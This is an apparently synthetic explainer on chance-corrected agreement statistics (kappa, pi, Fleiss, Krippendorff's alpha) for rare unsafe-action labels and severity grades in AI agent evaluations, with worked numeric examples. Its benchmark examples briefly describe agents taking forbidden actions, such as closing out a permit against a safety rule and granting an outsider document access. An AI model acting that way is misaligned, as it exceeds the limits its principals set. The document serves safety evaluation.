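# Chance-corrected agreement statistics for rare unsafe-action labels and severity grades of AI agents

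## Safety labels for agent actions and why percent agreement misleads

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can read files, send email, run code or change records, and it chooses each step based on what the last one returned. To measure how often an agent does something it should not, annotators label records of its runs as safe or unsafe, or grade how bad its conduct was. An annotator can be a person or another language model, called a "model judge". Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators working separately on the same records assign the same labels.

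The simplest measure of agreement between annotators is percent agreement, the share of records on which their labels match. Chance-corrected statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha adjust for the matches expected if annotators labelled at random. This correction matters most when one label is rare, as the label for unsafe actions often is.

### What annotators label

Annotators usually label a trajectory, which is the full record of one run, with the instructions, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) give a typical example in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, an automated framework for testing agents in simulated workplaces. An assistant in a building-permit office receives a summary stating that every inspection passed, but when it opens the source records, they list the fire-safety inspection as pending reinspection. A simulated user keeps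 mentioning the deadline, and the assistant moves the permit to final closeout, although the scenario's safety boundary prohibits this while the reinspection is open. That last tool call is an unsafe action, meaning an action that breaks the safety rule the annotators work from, so the whole trajectory gets the label unsafe.

Some studies label single actions instead. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer. Its annotators marked each of 2,264 actions from 558 trajectories as aligned or as misaligned in one of three ways.

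The labeling rule needs to be detailed. *LPS-Bench* (2026), also on computer-use agents, counts a trajectory as unsafe if the agent makes an unsafe commitment along the way, calls a risky tool without the required safeguard, relies on an unverified assumption or follows adversarial instructions. It has a third label for runs that fail to execute, and a tie-break rule that an unsafe commitment followed by a crash still counts as unsafe. Without the tie-break, two careful annotators could see the same events and pick different labels for reasons unrelated to safety.

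A binary safe/unsafe label yields a rate, which is often enough, but it lumps together very different conduct. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) compares an agent that saved an attacker's note to a file only it can read with an agent that gave an outsider standing access to a sensitive document. Benchmarks that count successful attacks record the two identically. Owiredu-Ashley instead proposes a severity grade, an ordered label for how bad an action was. The scale runs from L0 (no harmful effect) through L2 (a reversible action that affects only the current user) and L4 (an effect on another party or on shared state) to L6 (a chain of harmful actions that escalates). The grades give only an order, so L4 is worse than L2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the distance from L2 to L4 need not equal the distance from L4 to L6.

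A category names a kind of failure and has no order, so privacy harm is neither a higher nor a lower value than financial harm. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,000 agent trajectories for testing safety classifiers, labels each unsafe trajectory with one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 failure modes and one of 10 real-world harms. Category and severity also vary separately. Owiredu-Ashley points out that a privacy harm can be a draft that the user can still discard or a disclosure that nobody can take back. Two annotators who choose severity levels L4 and L5 nearly agree, and two who choose L0 and L6 do not, but disagreements between unordered categories have no such degrees.

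### Why the comparison comes before adjudication

Evaluators rank agents by unsafe rates computed from these labels. Li and colleagues score safety classifiers against them, and Jia and colleagues use them to check a model judge whose verdicts cover 25,728 runs. If another competent annotator with the same guidelines would have labelled the trajectories differently, each of these results depends partly on who did the labelling.

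The test is to have at least two annotators label the same items without seeing each other's answers. A study usually also needs one final label per item, so someone later settles disagreements by a vote, a discussion or a third person's ruling, which is called adjudication. An agreement figure has to come from the labels before adjudication, because afterwards each item has only one label.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), on agents that operate phones, follows this order. Two product-operations professionals labelled the same outputs without seeing each other's judgments, the model's name or any automated score. The agreement figure comes from those labels, and a third expert later resolved the disagreements. *AURA-Eval* (2026) also stores the final labels separately from the individual ones. In its human-labelled set, 165 items had unanimous labels, 67 had a majority and 11 ended in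 a tie. The final benchmark labels alone do not show which items split the annotators.

Checking existing labels is different from labeling independently. Five reviewers from the *ATBench* team went through all 1,000 trajectories, checked whether each trace supported its existing label, and changed 5 of the safe/unsafe verdicts. A reviewer who sees a proposed label will probably accept some labels that the same reviewer would not have chosen from scratch, so the 99.5% of verdicts left unchanged should not be read as an agreement rate between independent labelers. Li and colleagues describe the audit as a correction pass and keep it separate from their agreement study.

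### Three tables with the same percentage

With two annotators and a binary label, every item falls into one of four cells. Let *a* be the number of items both call unsafe, *b* the number only the first calls unsafe, *c* the number only the second calls unsafe, and *d* the number both call safe. Percent agreement, also known as observed agreement or Po, is

Po = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d).

The totals *a + b* and *a + c* are the numbers of items each annotator labelled unsafe. These totals and the matching ones for safe are called the marginals. The base rate is the share of labelled items that are unsafe.

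The three tables below are fictional, with round numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Each covers 1,000 trajectories.

| Table | Both unsafe (a) | Only first (b) | Only second (c) | Both safe (d) | Percent agreement | Share of the first annotator's flags that the second repeats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 | 98% | 98% |
| Rare | 10 | 10 | 10 | 970 | 98% | 50% |
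| No-overlap | 0 | 10 | 10 | 980 | 98% | 0% |

In the balanced table, the annotators clearly label trajectories the same way. In the rare table, each flags 20 trajectories, but the second annotator flags only half of those the first flagged. In the no-overlap table, each flags 10 and they never flag the same trajectory, so they do not interpret the rule against unsafe actions the same way. Percent agreement is 98% in all three tables because the formula counts *d* the same as *a*, and *d* is almost the whole table when unsafe actions are rare.

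In the last case, the two annotators flag 10 trajectories each, so they can disagree on at most 20, and 98% is the lowest percent agreement they could reach. If two annotators flag the same share p of the items, and p is no more than half, their agreement cannot fall below 1 − 2p. This minimum is 96% for the rare table and zero for the balanced one. Percent agreement in the high nineties can therefore be close to the highest possible value or equal to the lowest, depending on the base rate, which the percentage does not show.

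When unsafe actions are rare, an annotator can reach high percent agreement without reading the trajectories. Suppose one annotator flags 20 of 1,000 trajectories as unsafe and the other labels them all safe. They agree on the other 980, so their percent agreement is 98%. A script that labels every trajectory safe would score the same, and so would a model judge that had learned never to flag anything.

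Base rates this low are plausible. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of boundary violations by coding agents, some kinds of violation are rare because an agent asked to complete a function has little occasion to change the system's configuration or run into an execution timeout.

### Reading a published percentage

To check their model judge, Jia and colleagues had students with a background in artificial intelligence label 160 trajectories. Each trajectory went to a pair of annotators, who worked separately and did not see the judge's label. The pairs gave the same safe/unsafe label on 128 trajectories, or 80.0%. Whether that is good depends on how often the annotators used each label, and the study does not report it. Imagine two annotators who never look at the trajectories and each call a random half of them unsafe. They would both say unsafe on a quarter of the items and both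 say safe on another quarter, so they would match on 50%. If each called four fifths unsafe, they would match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. So 80% sits 30 points above blind guessing in one case and 12 points above it in the other. (Kappa, which is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe for the agreement expected by chance, turns this comparison into a single number.)

The first case may be nearer the truth, since on average 47.1% of runs in the full experiment counted as unsafe. But the rate varied widely between scenarios. One of the model judges, Llama-4-Maverick, labeled 12.3% of runs unsafe in the scenarios about ignoring an interruption and 78.0% in those about misleading context. Annotators guessing blindly at those rates would agree on about 78% and 66% of items. The audit pooled results from all 16 kinds of scenario, so the same 80% agreement could include kinds on which the annotators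 did hardly better than chance.

Percent agreement also doesn't show which annotator in each pair chose the unsafe label in the 32 disagreements. If both chose it equally often, the trajectories were probably hard to judge. If one annotator in each pair chose it nearly every time, that annotator applied a stricter standard, and a clearer guideline might fix the problem.

The model judge's percent agreement with the humans was higher when trajectories that divided the humans were excluded. The judge matched 250 of 320 individual human labels (78.1%), but on the 128 trajectories where the two humans agreed, it matched them 109 times (85.2%). On the other 32, it had to match one human and contradict the other. Those 32 matches, plus two for each of the 109, make up the 250. *LPS-Bench* also leaves disputed trajectories out of its match rate. Two annotators disagreed on 6 of 216 trajectories,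 and the 96.19% match between an automated judge and the humans covers the other 210.

In the *ATBench* agreement study, three graduate students each categorised the same 50 unsafe trajectories, and Li and colleagues compared their answers with the audited benchmark labels. The students matched those labels on 84.7% of answers for the source of risk, 67.3% for the failure mode and 84.7% for the real-world harm. Li and colleagues conclude that some failure modes are too similar to tell apart reliably, which seems fair.

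However, the figures measure the students' agreement with a reference, not with each other. On failure mode, one student matched the reference on 35 trajectories and another on 36. Those two could have agreed with each other on as few as 21 (if they never mislabeled the same trajectory) or as many as 49 (if they made nearly all the same mistakes). And since all 50 trajectories were already classed as unsafe, the study does not test the distinction between safe and unsafe.

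The 67.3% is also not necessarily worse than the 80.0% of *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, and may well reflect more shared judgment. Two people who pick evenly at random among 14 failure modes match about 7% of the time, against 50% for two labels. Checking this would require knowing how evenly the 14 modes occurred, since chance matches would be more common if one or two modes dominated the sample.

With graded labels, percent agreement also depends on what counts as a match. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) scores the safety of an agent's tool calls from 0 to 3 and reports that human and automatic scores fall within one point of each other in 96.7% of comparisons. On a four-point scale, two scorers choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. The benchmark also treats a score of 2 or more as a pass, so a human 1 and an automatic 2 count as agreeing even though the human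 score fails the agent and the automatic score passes it.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports both percent agreement and a chance-corrected statistic, though for chat responses rather than agent actions. The study tested whether each model judge gave the same verdicts when it saw the same responses in six languages. When judging whether responses were refusals, Command-A gave matching verdicts 99.89% of the time for advice in regulated fields such as finance, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.00, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For queries about violence and other overt harms, its verdicts matched 95.97% of the time, and alpha was 0.91. Refusals were almost absent from the first set but common in the second. Percent agreement alone would have ranked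 the two results in the wrong order.

Percent agreement is still worth reporting. It is easy to understand and converts directly into a count: 80.0% agreement on 160 trajectories means 32 disputed ones that someone can review. Unlike the coefficients, it is also defined for every set of labels. When GPT-4o-Mini judged the safety of the regulated-advice responses, it gave the same verdict for every response in every language. The table shows 100% agreement but a dash for alpha, because with no variation in the labels, the chance correction divides zero by zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of figure, partly because a coefficient near zero is ambiguous by itself. It can come from judges who constantly contradict each other or from judges who almost always match on a label that almost never changes, and the percentage distinguishes these cases. For two annotators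 and a binary label, the four cell counts fit on one line and let a reader calculate either figure.

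## How kappa and alpha subtract chance agreement

Kappa and its relatives share one formula, built from the observed agreement, Po, and the agreement expected by chance, Pe. The annotators beat chance by Po − Pe. If they had matched on every item, they would have beaten it by 1 − Pe, which is the most anyone could manage. Dividing the first amount by the second gives

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

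Kappa is therefore the fraction of the possible agreement beyond chance that the annotators reached. It equals 1 only if they match on every item. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) points out that kappa is otherwise lower than percent agreement, because some matches always come from chance.

A kappa of 0 means that the annotators agreed exactly as often as the chance model predicts, which can happen even when the percentage agreement looks fairly high. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a teaching page from the University of York, two observers agree on 68% of subjects but have a kappa of 0.

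A negative kappa means fewer matches than chance predicts. Kappa reaches its minimum of −1 when two annotators each call half the items unsafe and disagree on every one. When flags are rare, kappa cannot come close to −1. In the no-overlap table, where the annotators never flag the same trajectory, Pe is 0.9802 and kappa is −0.01. A value slightly below zero may therefore mean total disagreement about which trajectories are unsafe.

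### Cohen's kappa on the rare table

*Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) traces kappa to a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen, who designed it for two raters and unordered categories. In Cohen's chance model, each annotator keeps their own rate of using each label but assigns labels without regard to the trajectory's content.

In the rare table, Po is 0.98 and each annotator flags 20 of the 1,000 trajectories, a rate of 0.02. Under the chance model, both flag the same trajectory with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both call it safe with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Adding the two gives Pe = 0.9608, and

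kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0192 / 0.0392 = 0.49.

The same calculation in numbers of trajectories shows where the 0.49 comes from.

| Cell | Observed | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both unsafe | 10 | 0.4 |
| Only the first annotator | 10 | 19.6 |
| Only the second annotator | 10 | 19.6 |
| Both safe | 970 | 960.4 |

Chance predicts 960.8 matches and the annotators managed 980. They gained 19.2 matches out of a possible 39.2, just under half.

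Because kappa's numerator and denominator are both small here, rounding the agreement percentage can change kappa substantially. Suppose a study reports only that two annotators flagged 20 trajectories each, with 98% agreement across all 1,000, rounded to the nearest percent. The annotators could have shared 8 to 12 flags, so kappa could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.59. To recompute kappa, a reader needs the cell counts or an agreement percentage with at least one decimal place.

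### Chance is a model of labelling

Pe is calculated from a model of how annotators would have distributed labels without the kind of agreement under study, so a different model gives a different Pe for the same labels. Menzner and Leidner (2026) warn in *Multi-Label Agreement* that the word "chance" can hide the fact that Pe is not observed.

Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators labelled 100 dialogue utterances as statements or requests for information. They agreed on 70. One annotator labelled 30 utterances as statements and the other labelled 40. S assumes that chance labelling picks either label with equal probability, so Pe is 0.5 and S is 0.4. Pi, which William Scott proposed in 1955, assumes that both annotators draw from one common distribution, here with 35% statements, so Pe is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 and pi is 0.341. Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own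 rate, so Pe is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and kappa is 0.348.

The three models differ little here because both annotators used the two labels fairly evenly. On the rare table, the equal-probability model would give a Pe of 0.5 instead of Cohen's 0.9608, which would almost double the coefficient for the same labels.

Cohen's and Scott's models both estimate the chance rates from all the labels the annotators gave, including those they gave after careful reading. Kilem Gwet, who devised a rival coefficient, considers this unacceptable because it treats every label as if the annotator had assigned it at random. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) presents this objection alongside a reply by Helena Kraemer and co-authors, who say that high reliability is simply hard to achieve when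 the subjects are nearly all alike.

Gwet's criticism is reasonable if Pe is supposed to estimate how many of the matches were lucky guesses. An annotator who flags 2% of trajectories because 2% of them break the rule is not guessing. But Pe can also be interpreted more modestly, without assuming that anyone guessed, as the expected agreement between two annotators who know how common each label is but nothing about the individual trajectory. Kappa then measures how much reading the trajectories added to that agreement.

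The choice of chance model can change whether a set of labels is judged reliable, so Menzner and Leidner recommend selecting the main one in advance. A team that computes several coefficients and reports the highest learns little about how well its annotators agree.

### Separate and pooled marginals

Scott's pi uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but computes Pe differently. It pools both annotators' labels into a single unsafe rate, p = (2a + b + c) / (2N), for N items with cell counts a, b, c and d. Then Pe = p² + (1 − p)². On the rare table, p is 40 / 2,000 = 0.02, so Pe is again 0.9608 and pi is 0.49.

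Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ only when one annotator flags more often than the other. With two labels, if the annotators' unsafe rates are p₁ and p₂, Scott's expected chance agreement (Pe) exceeds Cohen's by (p₁ − p₂)² / 2. Kappa is therefore never lower than pi, and the gap widens as the annotators' rates diverge.

The gap between Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi can be wide, as in this invented case with common labels. A strict annotator flags 60 of 100 trajectories, and a lenient one flags 20 of those 60. They agree on 60 trajectories, 20 that both flag and 40 that neither flags. Cohen's Pe is 0.44, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Scott's Pe is 0.52, which gives a pi of 0.17.

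Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that a systematic difference between annotators is evidence that the labels are unreliable, yet Cohen's chance correction lets such a difference raise kappa. They also want a score of 0 to mean that the labels have no relation to the items, whereas kappa is 0 when the two annotators are statistically independent of each other.

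Artstein and Poesio see less of a paradox. They note that observed and expected agreement come from the same labels, so it is misleading to imagine the annotators' rates moving apart while Po stays fixed. They argue that pi and kappa suit different purposes. Most large datasets have one label per item, and the agreement study covers only a small part of the data. The aim is then to predict what would happen if someone else had done the labelling. Replacing a lenient annotator with a strict one would change the results, and pi counts that difference in full. Kappa is more relevant to how far to trust the labels on which two particular annotators agree. They give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist, who will seldom agree, but whose advice when they do deserves more confidence than the same advice from two optimists.

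The argument favours pi for agent evaluations because a model's unsafe rate is usually calculated from labels by whoever happened to label each run, or by a single model judge.

When unsafe labels are rare, though, the dispute barely affects the numbers. If the first annotator in the rare table instead flags 30 trajectories and the second flags 10, all of which the first also flagged, percent agreement is still 98%. Kappa is then 0.492 and pi is 0.490, although one annotator flags three times as often as the other. In general, when both annotators rarely flag anything, the gap between kappa and pi is at most slightly more than half the share of items on which the annotators disagree.

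The gap reaches that limit when one annotator never flags anything. If the other flags 20 of 1,000 trajectories, Cohen's Pe is 0.02 × 0 + 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, which equals Po, so kappa is exactly 0 and pi is −0.01.

### Three or more annotators

In *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, Fleiss (1971) extended chance correction to any fixed number of labels per item. Fleiss called the result a generalised kappa, which has caused confusion. Gwet (2020) points out in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that with two annotators it reduces to Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools everyone's labels to find Pe.

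With three annotators, "the share of items on which they agree" no longer has an obvious meaning, since two may agree and the third dissent. Fleiss counts pairs. Three annotators form three pairs on each trajectory. If all three give the same label, all three pairs agree. If one dissents, only one pair does. An invented study of 500 trajectories gives these counts:

| Annotators who flag the trajectory | Trajectories | Agreeing pairs on each | Agreeing pairs in total |
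| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 0 | 480 | 3 | 1,440 |
| Total | 500 | | 1,472 |

Of 1,500 pairs, 1,472 agree, so Po is 0.981. The annotators gave 6 × 3 + 4 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 36 unsafe labels out of 1,500, so p is 0.024. Pe is 0.024² + 0.976² = 0.953, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.60.

If *x* out of *J* annotators flag an item, the share of annotator pairs that agree on it is [x(x − 1) + (J − x)(J − x − 1)] / [J(J − 1)]. Po is the average of this share over all items.

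Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels for every item, but the labels need not come from the same people. A team with twelve annotators can send each trajectory to any three of them. Cohen's kappa does not fit that design because it estimates separate rates for two fixed annotators. Fleiss' kappa is calculated from the label counts for each item, which do not record who gave which label. If one of the twelve flags five times as often as the others, the coefficient falls a little, but the team cannot tell why from the coefficient alone. A team should keep the individual labels and compare the annotators' flag rates directly.

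Cohen's kappa also has a version for several annotators, which keeps their rates separate. Artstein and Poesio show that the difference between separate and pooled rates matters less as the number of annotators grows. In one of their studies, with 18 annotators, the choice changed the coefficient in the third decimal place at most. They also consider these multi-annotator coefficients better practice than averaging the coefficients for each pair of annotators.

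Strongly negative values are harder to reach with more annotators. When three people choose between two labels, at least two must agree, so Po cannot fall below one third. Menzner and Leidner show how to find the minimum for a given number of flags, which occurs when the flags are spread as evenly as possible over the items. In the study of 500 trajectories, kappa would reach its minimum of −0.02 if the 36 flags were on 36 different trajectories.

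Fleiss' kappa assumes that each annotator picks exactly one label per item, but some guidelines let annotators tick every kind of violation they find in a trajectory. Averaging a separate kappa for each kind fails when nobody ticks one of the kinds, because Pe is then 1 and that kappa is undefined, as Moons and Vandervieren observe. Averaging Po and Pe across the kinds before computing kappa avoids this problem but gives rare kinds little weight. Menzner and Leidner prove that with pooled marginals, the combined coefficient is a weighted average of the separate ones, in which a kind with base rate p has weight 2p(1 − p).

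Rare kinds of violation therefore have little effect on the combined kappa. If annotators tick one kind on 40% of trajectories, with a kappa of 0.9, and another on 2%, with a kappa of 0.2, the combined kappa is 0.85. Judging agreement on the rare kind requires its own kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff, who works on the analysis of media content, built a coefficient from disagreement instead of agreement:

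alpha = 1 − Do / De,

where Do is the observed disagreement and De the disagreement expected by chance. For labels that either match or do not, Do is 1 − Po, and the formula is algebraically the same as (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe). Working with disagreement makes it possible to count some disagreements as worse than others through a distance function, which ordered grades need. The other gain is that items can have different numbers of labels.

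Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from a coincidence matrix, a table of all the pairs of labels given to the same item. Each pair goes in twice, once in each order, so the table counts labels where an ordinary two-way table counts items. A trajectory that both annotators flag adds two unsafe–unsafe entries. One that only one of them flags adds one unsafe–safe entry and one safe–unsafe entry. The rare table becomes:

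| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Safe | 20 | 1,940 | 1,960 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

The totals are the numbers of unsafe and safe labels from both annotators together, so alpha pools the marginals as Scott's pi does. With two labels, the calculation needs only one of the two disagreement cells:

alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × (unsafe–safe entries) / (unsafe labels × safe labels),

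where *n* is the total number of labels. Here that is 1 − (1,999 × 20) / (40 × 1,960) = 0.49.

The n − 1 corrects for small samples. The disagreement expected by chance is how much two labels drawn at random from all 2,000 would differ on average. Scott and Fleiss in effect put the first label back before drawing the second, so a label can be paired with itself. Krippendorff leaves the first label out, which makes the expected disagreement slightly larger and alpha slightly higher. When every item has the same number of labels, alpha equals pi (or Fleiss' kappa, with more annotators) plus (1 − pi) / n.

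On the rare table, this correction adds 0.0003, but it is noticeable in a very small study. In an example from Krippendorff, two observers give ten items a yes/no label and disagree on four. Alpha is 0.095, about twice Scott's pi of 0.048 for the same labels. Both figures are close to zero, and with only ten items, neither is very reliable.

Alpha is most useful when labels are missing. An item with *m* labels has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair enters the matrix with weight 1 / (m − 1), so the item adds *m* to the total. A trajectory labelled unsafe, unsafe and safe has six ordered pairs, each with weight one half. It adds 1 to each of the unsafe–unsafe, unsafe–safe and safe–unsafe cells. If the third annotator had skipped the trajectory, the two remaining unsafe labels would add 2 to the unsafe–unsafe cell.

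An item with a single label has no pairs to compare, so alpha excludes that label even if it is correct. The label counts toward neither the observed disagreement nor the rates used to calculate the expected disagreement. In Krippendorff's example, four observers gave 41 values to 12 items, and 40 of them count because one item received only one value.

Suppose some labels were missing from the 500 trajectories of the three-annotator study. Of the 480 that nobody flagged, 80 have only two labels and 20 have only one. Of the ten with one flag, two are missing one safe label each. That leaves 1,358 labels that can form pairs, 36 of them unsafe, and 14 entries in the unsafe–safe cell. Alpha is 1 − (1,357 × 14) / (36 × 1,322) = 0.60, the same as with all the labels present.

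Fleiss' kappa cannot be computed from these data as they stand because some trajectories lack a label. The usual fix is to drop those trajectories, which here means 102 of the 500. Almost all of them are uncontroversial, but the annotators disagreed on two. Dropping all 102 raises Fleiss' kappa to 0.64, even though the annotators are no more consistent than before.

Gaps like these are common when several people share the work. In Hayes and Krippendorff's example, five observers rated the tone of 40 newspaper articles. A full set would have had 200 ratings and 400 pairs, but the observers supplied 159 ratings, which gave 239 pairs.

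### Choosing by study design

The table below collects the results for the invented examples, to three decimals.

| Example | Cohen's kappa | Scott's pi or Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare table, 20 flags each | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| The same with 30 and 10 flags | 0.492 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Three annotators, all labels present | does not apply | 0.602 | 0.602 |
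| Three annotators, with gaps | does not apply | 0.637 (complete items only) | 0.601 |
| 100 trajectories, strict and lenient annotator | 0.286 | 0.167 | 0.171 |

The formulas really disagree only in the last row, where unsafe labels are common and the annotators apply very different standards. The 0.637 comes from discarding data. When unsafe labels are rare and the data are complete, the coefficients use nearly the same Pe and give nearly the same result. Blackman and Koval (1993) reach a related theoretical result, that Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi are equivalent in large samples under a statistical model Kraemer proposed in 1979.

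Agreement on one more trajectory would change the result far more than the choice of coefficient does. If the two annotators in the rare table had shared 11 of their 20 flags instead of 10, all the coefficients would have risen from 0.49 to 0.54, an increase about twenty times the largest gap between them in the first two rows.

The study's design is therefore a better guide to choosing a coefficient than any theory of chance. If the same two annotators label every trajectory, any of these coefficients will do, though pi or alpha is preferable when one annotator is much stricter. If a pool of annotators shares the work and every item gets the same number of labels, Fleiss' kappa fits. If some items have more labels than others, alpha uses all the labels that can form a pair. Hayes and Krippendorff want alpha to be the standard in every case. Krippendorff invented alpha, but their advice has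 no real drawback for rare binary labels, because alpha gives practically the same number as the alternatives on complete data and still works when labels are missing.

A study should name its coefficient in full. "Kappa = 0.60" for three annotators could be Fleiss' kappa, the average of the three pairwise Cohen's kappas, or the several-annotator version of Cohen's kappa. If labels were missing, the reader also needs to know how many trajectories the authors dropped.

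## What happens to kappa when unsafe actions are rare

Two annotators can give the same label to nearly every trajectory and still have a kappa near zero. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in a 1990 paper, *High agreement but low kappa*, as one of two paradoxes. Several AI studies from 2026 cite the paper to explain low kappas on rare labels.

Kappa falls when unsafe actions are rare, but a low value still usually means that the annotators disagreed about which trajectories were unsafe, because at low base rates kappa very nearly equals their rate of agreement on the unsafe trajectories.

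### The two paradoxes

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) restates the first paradox in terms of the marginals. Kappa can be low despite high observed agreement when both annotators use one label much more than the other. The three constructed tables of 1,000 trajectories show how low kappa can be.

| Table | Observed agreement (Po) | Expected agreement (Pe) | Kappa |
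| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced | 0.98 | 0.5000 | 0.96 |
| Rare | 0.98 | 0.9608 | 0.49 |
| No-overlap | 0.98 | 0.9802 | −0.01 |

The fall in kappa is easier to follow if we compare observed with expected disagreement, as alpha does. The annotators disagree on 2% of trajectories in all three tables. In the balanced table, the disagreement expected by chance is 50%, so 2% is very good. In the rare table it is 3.92%, so the annotators have only about halved it. In the no-overlap table it is 1.98%, so they disagree slightly more than expected by chance.

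Kappa falls only slightly when the imbalance between positive and negative cases is moderate, but much more when it is severe. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa*, a teaching page, starts with two observers who agree on 90% of cases. Their agreements are split evenly between positive and negative, and kappa is 0.80. If the agreed positives outnumber the agreed negatives by 2.6 to 1, kappa is still 0.76. With 5 agreed positives, 85 agreed negatives and the same 10 disagreements, kappa is 0.44.

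The second paradox is that, for the same observed agreement, annotators who use the labels at different rates can get a higher kappa than annotators whose rates match. In an invented example, two annotators each flag 65 of 100 trajectories and agree on 60 of the 100, which gives a kappa of 0.12. If one instead flags 65 and the other flags 25 of those 65, they still agree on 60, but their kappa is 0.30. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* (2014) explains that annotators with similar marginals usually have a higher expected agreement, so the same observed agreement gives them a lower kappa.

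The first paradox is the one that affects agent-safety labels. When unsafe labels are rare, both annotators label nearly everything safe, so their marginals cannot differ by much and the second paradox hardly matters.

### Kappa as agreement on the unsafe label

Positive agreement leaves out the trajectories that both annotators call safe. With the cell counts *a* (both unsafe) and *b* and *c* (only one unsafe), it is

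positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c).

Positive agreement is the fraction of all flags, counting both annotators' flags, that fall on actions the other annotator also flagged. In the rare table, 20 of the 40 flags do, so positive agreement is 0.50. It is 0.98 in the balanced table and 0 in the no-overlap table.

These values are close to the kappas because correcting positive agreement for chance, the way kappa corrects percent agreement, gives kappa exactly.

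To see this, let the annotators flag shares p₁ and p₂ of the N trajectories. Then (2a + b + c) / N = p₁ + p₂. Under Cohen's chance model both annotators flag a share p₁p₂, so the positive agreement expected by chance is 2p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂). Subtract this from the observed positive agreement, divide by 1 minus the same quantity, and multiply top and bottom by p₁ + p₂. The result is

(2a/N − 2p₁p₂) / (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂).

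For kappa, Po is 1 − (p₁ + p₂) + 2a/N, and Pe is 1 − (p₁ + p₂) + 2p₁p₂. The numerator above is therefore Po − Pe = 2a/N − 2p₁p₂, and the denominator is 1 − Pe = p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂.

When both annotators flag the same share p, the positive agreement expected by chance is just p, and

kappa = (positive agreement − p) / (1 − p).

For the rare table, kappa is (0.50 − 0.02) / 0.98 = 0.49. When p is 2%, kappa is at most about 0.02 below positive agreement. Chance correction lowers the score so little because two annotators who each flag 2% of trajectories at random will seldom flag the same one.

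The same proof works for the safe label. Agreement on safe trajectories, 2d / (2d + b + c), is 0.990 in the rare table, against 0.980 expected by chance, and correcting it for chance also gives 0.49. Kappa therefore does count agreement on safe trajectories, but two annotators who each called 98% of trajectories safe at random would reach nearly the same figure.

This explains much of the first paradox. Anyone who will use the labels to count unsafe actions, or to choose examples of them for training a classifier, should worry about a kappa of 0.49 whatever the percent agreement.

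### The same annotators at different base rates

A low kappa does not have to mean careless annotators. Suppose that two annotators each catch 90% of the unsafe trajectories and correctly pass 98% of the safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Keep those rates fixed and change only the base rate:

| Base rate | Share each annotator flags | Observed agreement | Positive agreement | Kappa |
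| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 46.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 10.8% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

As the base rate of unsafe actions falls, percent agreement rises, while kappa drops to about a third of its starting value. At a base rate of one in a thousand, kappa would be 0.04.

To get the formula, let *s* be the share of unsafe items an annotator catches, *f* the share of safe items that an annotator wrongly flags, and π the base rate. Each annotator flags a share p = sπ + f(1 − π). Both flag the same item with probability s²π + f²(1 − π), which exceeds the chance value p² by (s − f)²π(1 − π). Since the two annotators have equal flag rates,

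kappa = (s − f)² π(1 − π) / [p(1 − p)].

Blackman and Koval show that Cohen's kappa can be read as an intraclass correlation as well as a chance-corrected agreement. This correlation is the variance between trajectories in the probability of a flag, divided by the total variance of a single label. When almost every trajectory is safe, the trajectories hardly differ in how likely they are to be flagged, so most of the variation in the labels comes from the annotators' mistakes.

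In this example, most of those mistakes are false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, 10 of 1,000 trajectories are unsafe. Each annotator catches 9 of them and also flags about 20 of the 990 safe ones, so fewer than a third of the flags are correct. Training the annotators to catch all 10 would raise kappa only from 0.27 to 0.33, while cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% of safe trajectories would raise it to 0.74. When a rare label has a low kappa, the first thing to check is probably the borderline conduct that annotators flag too readily.

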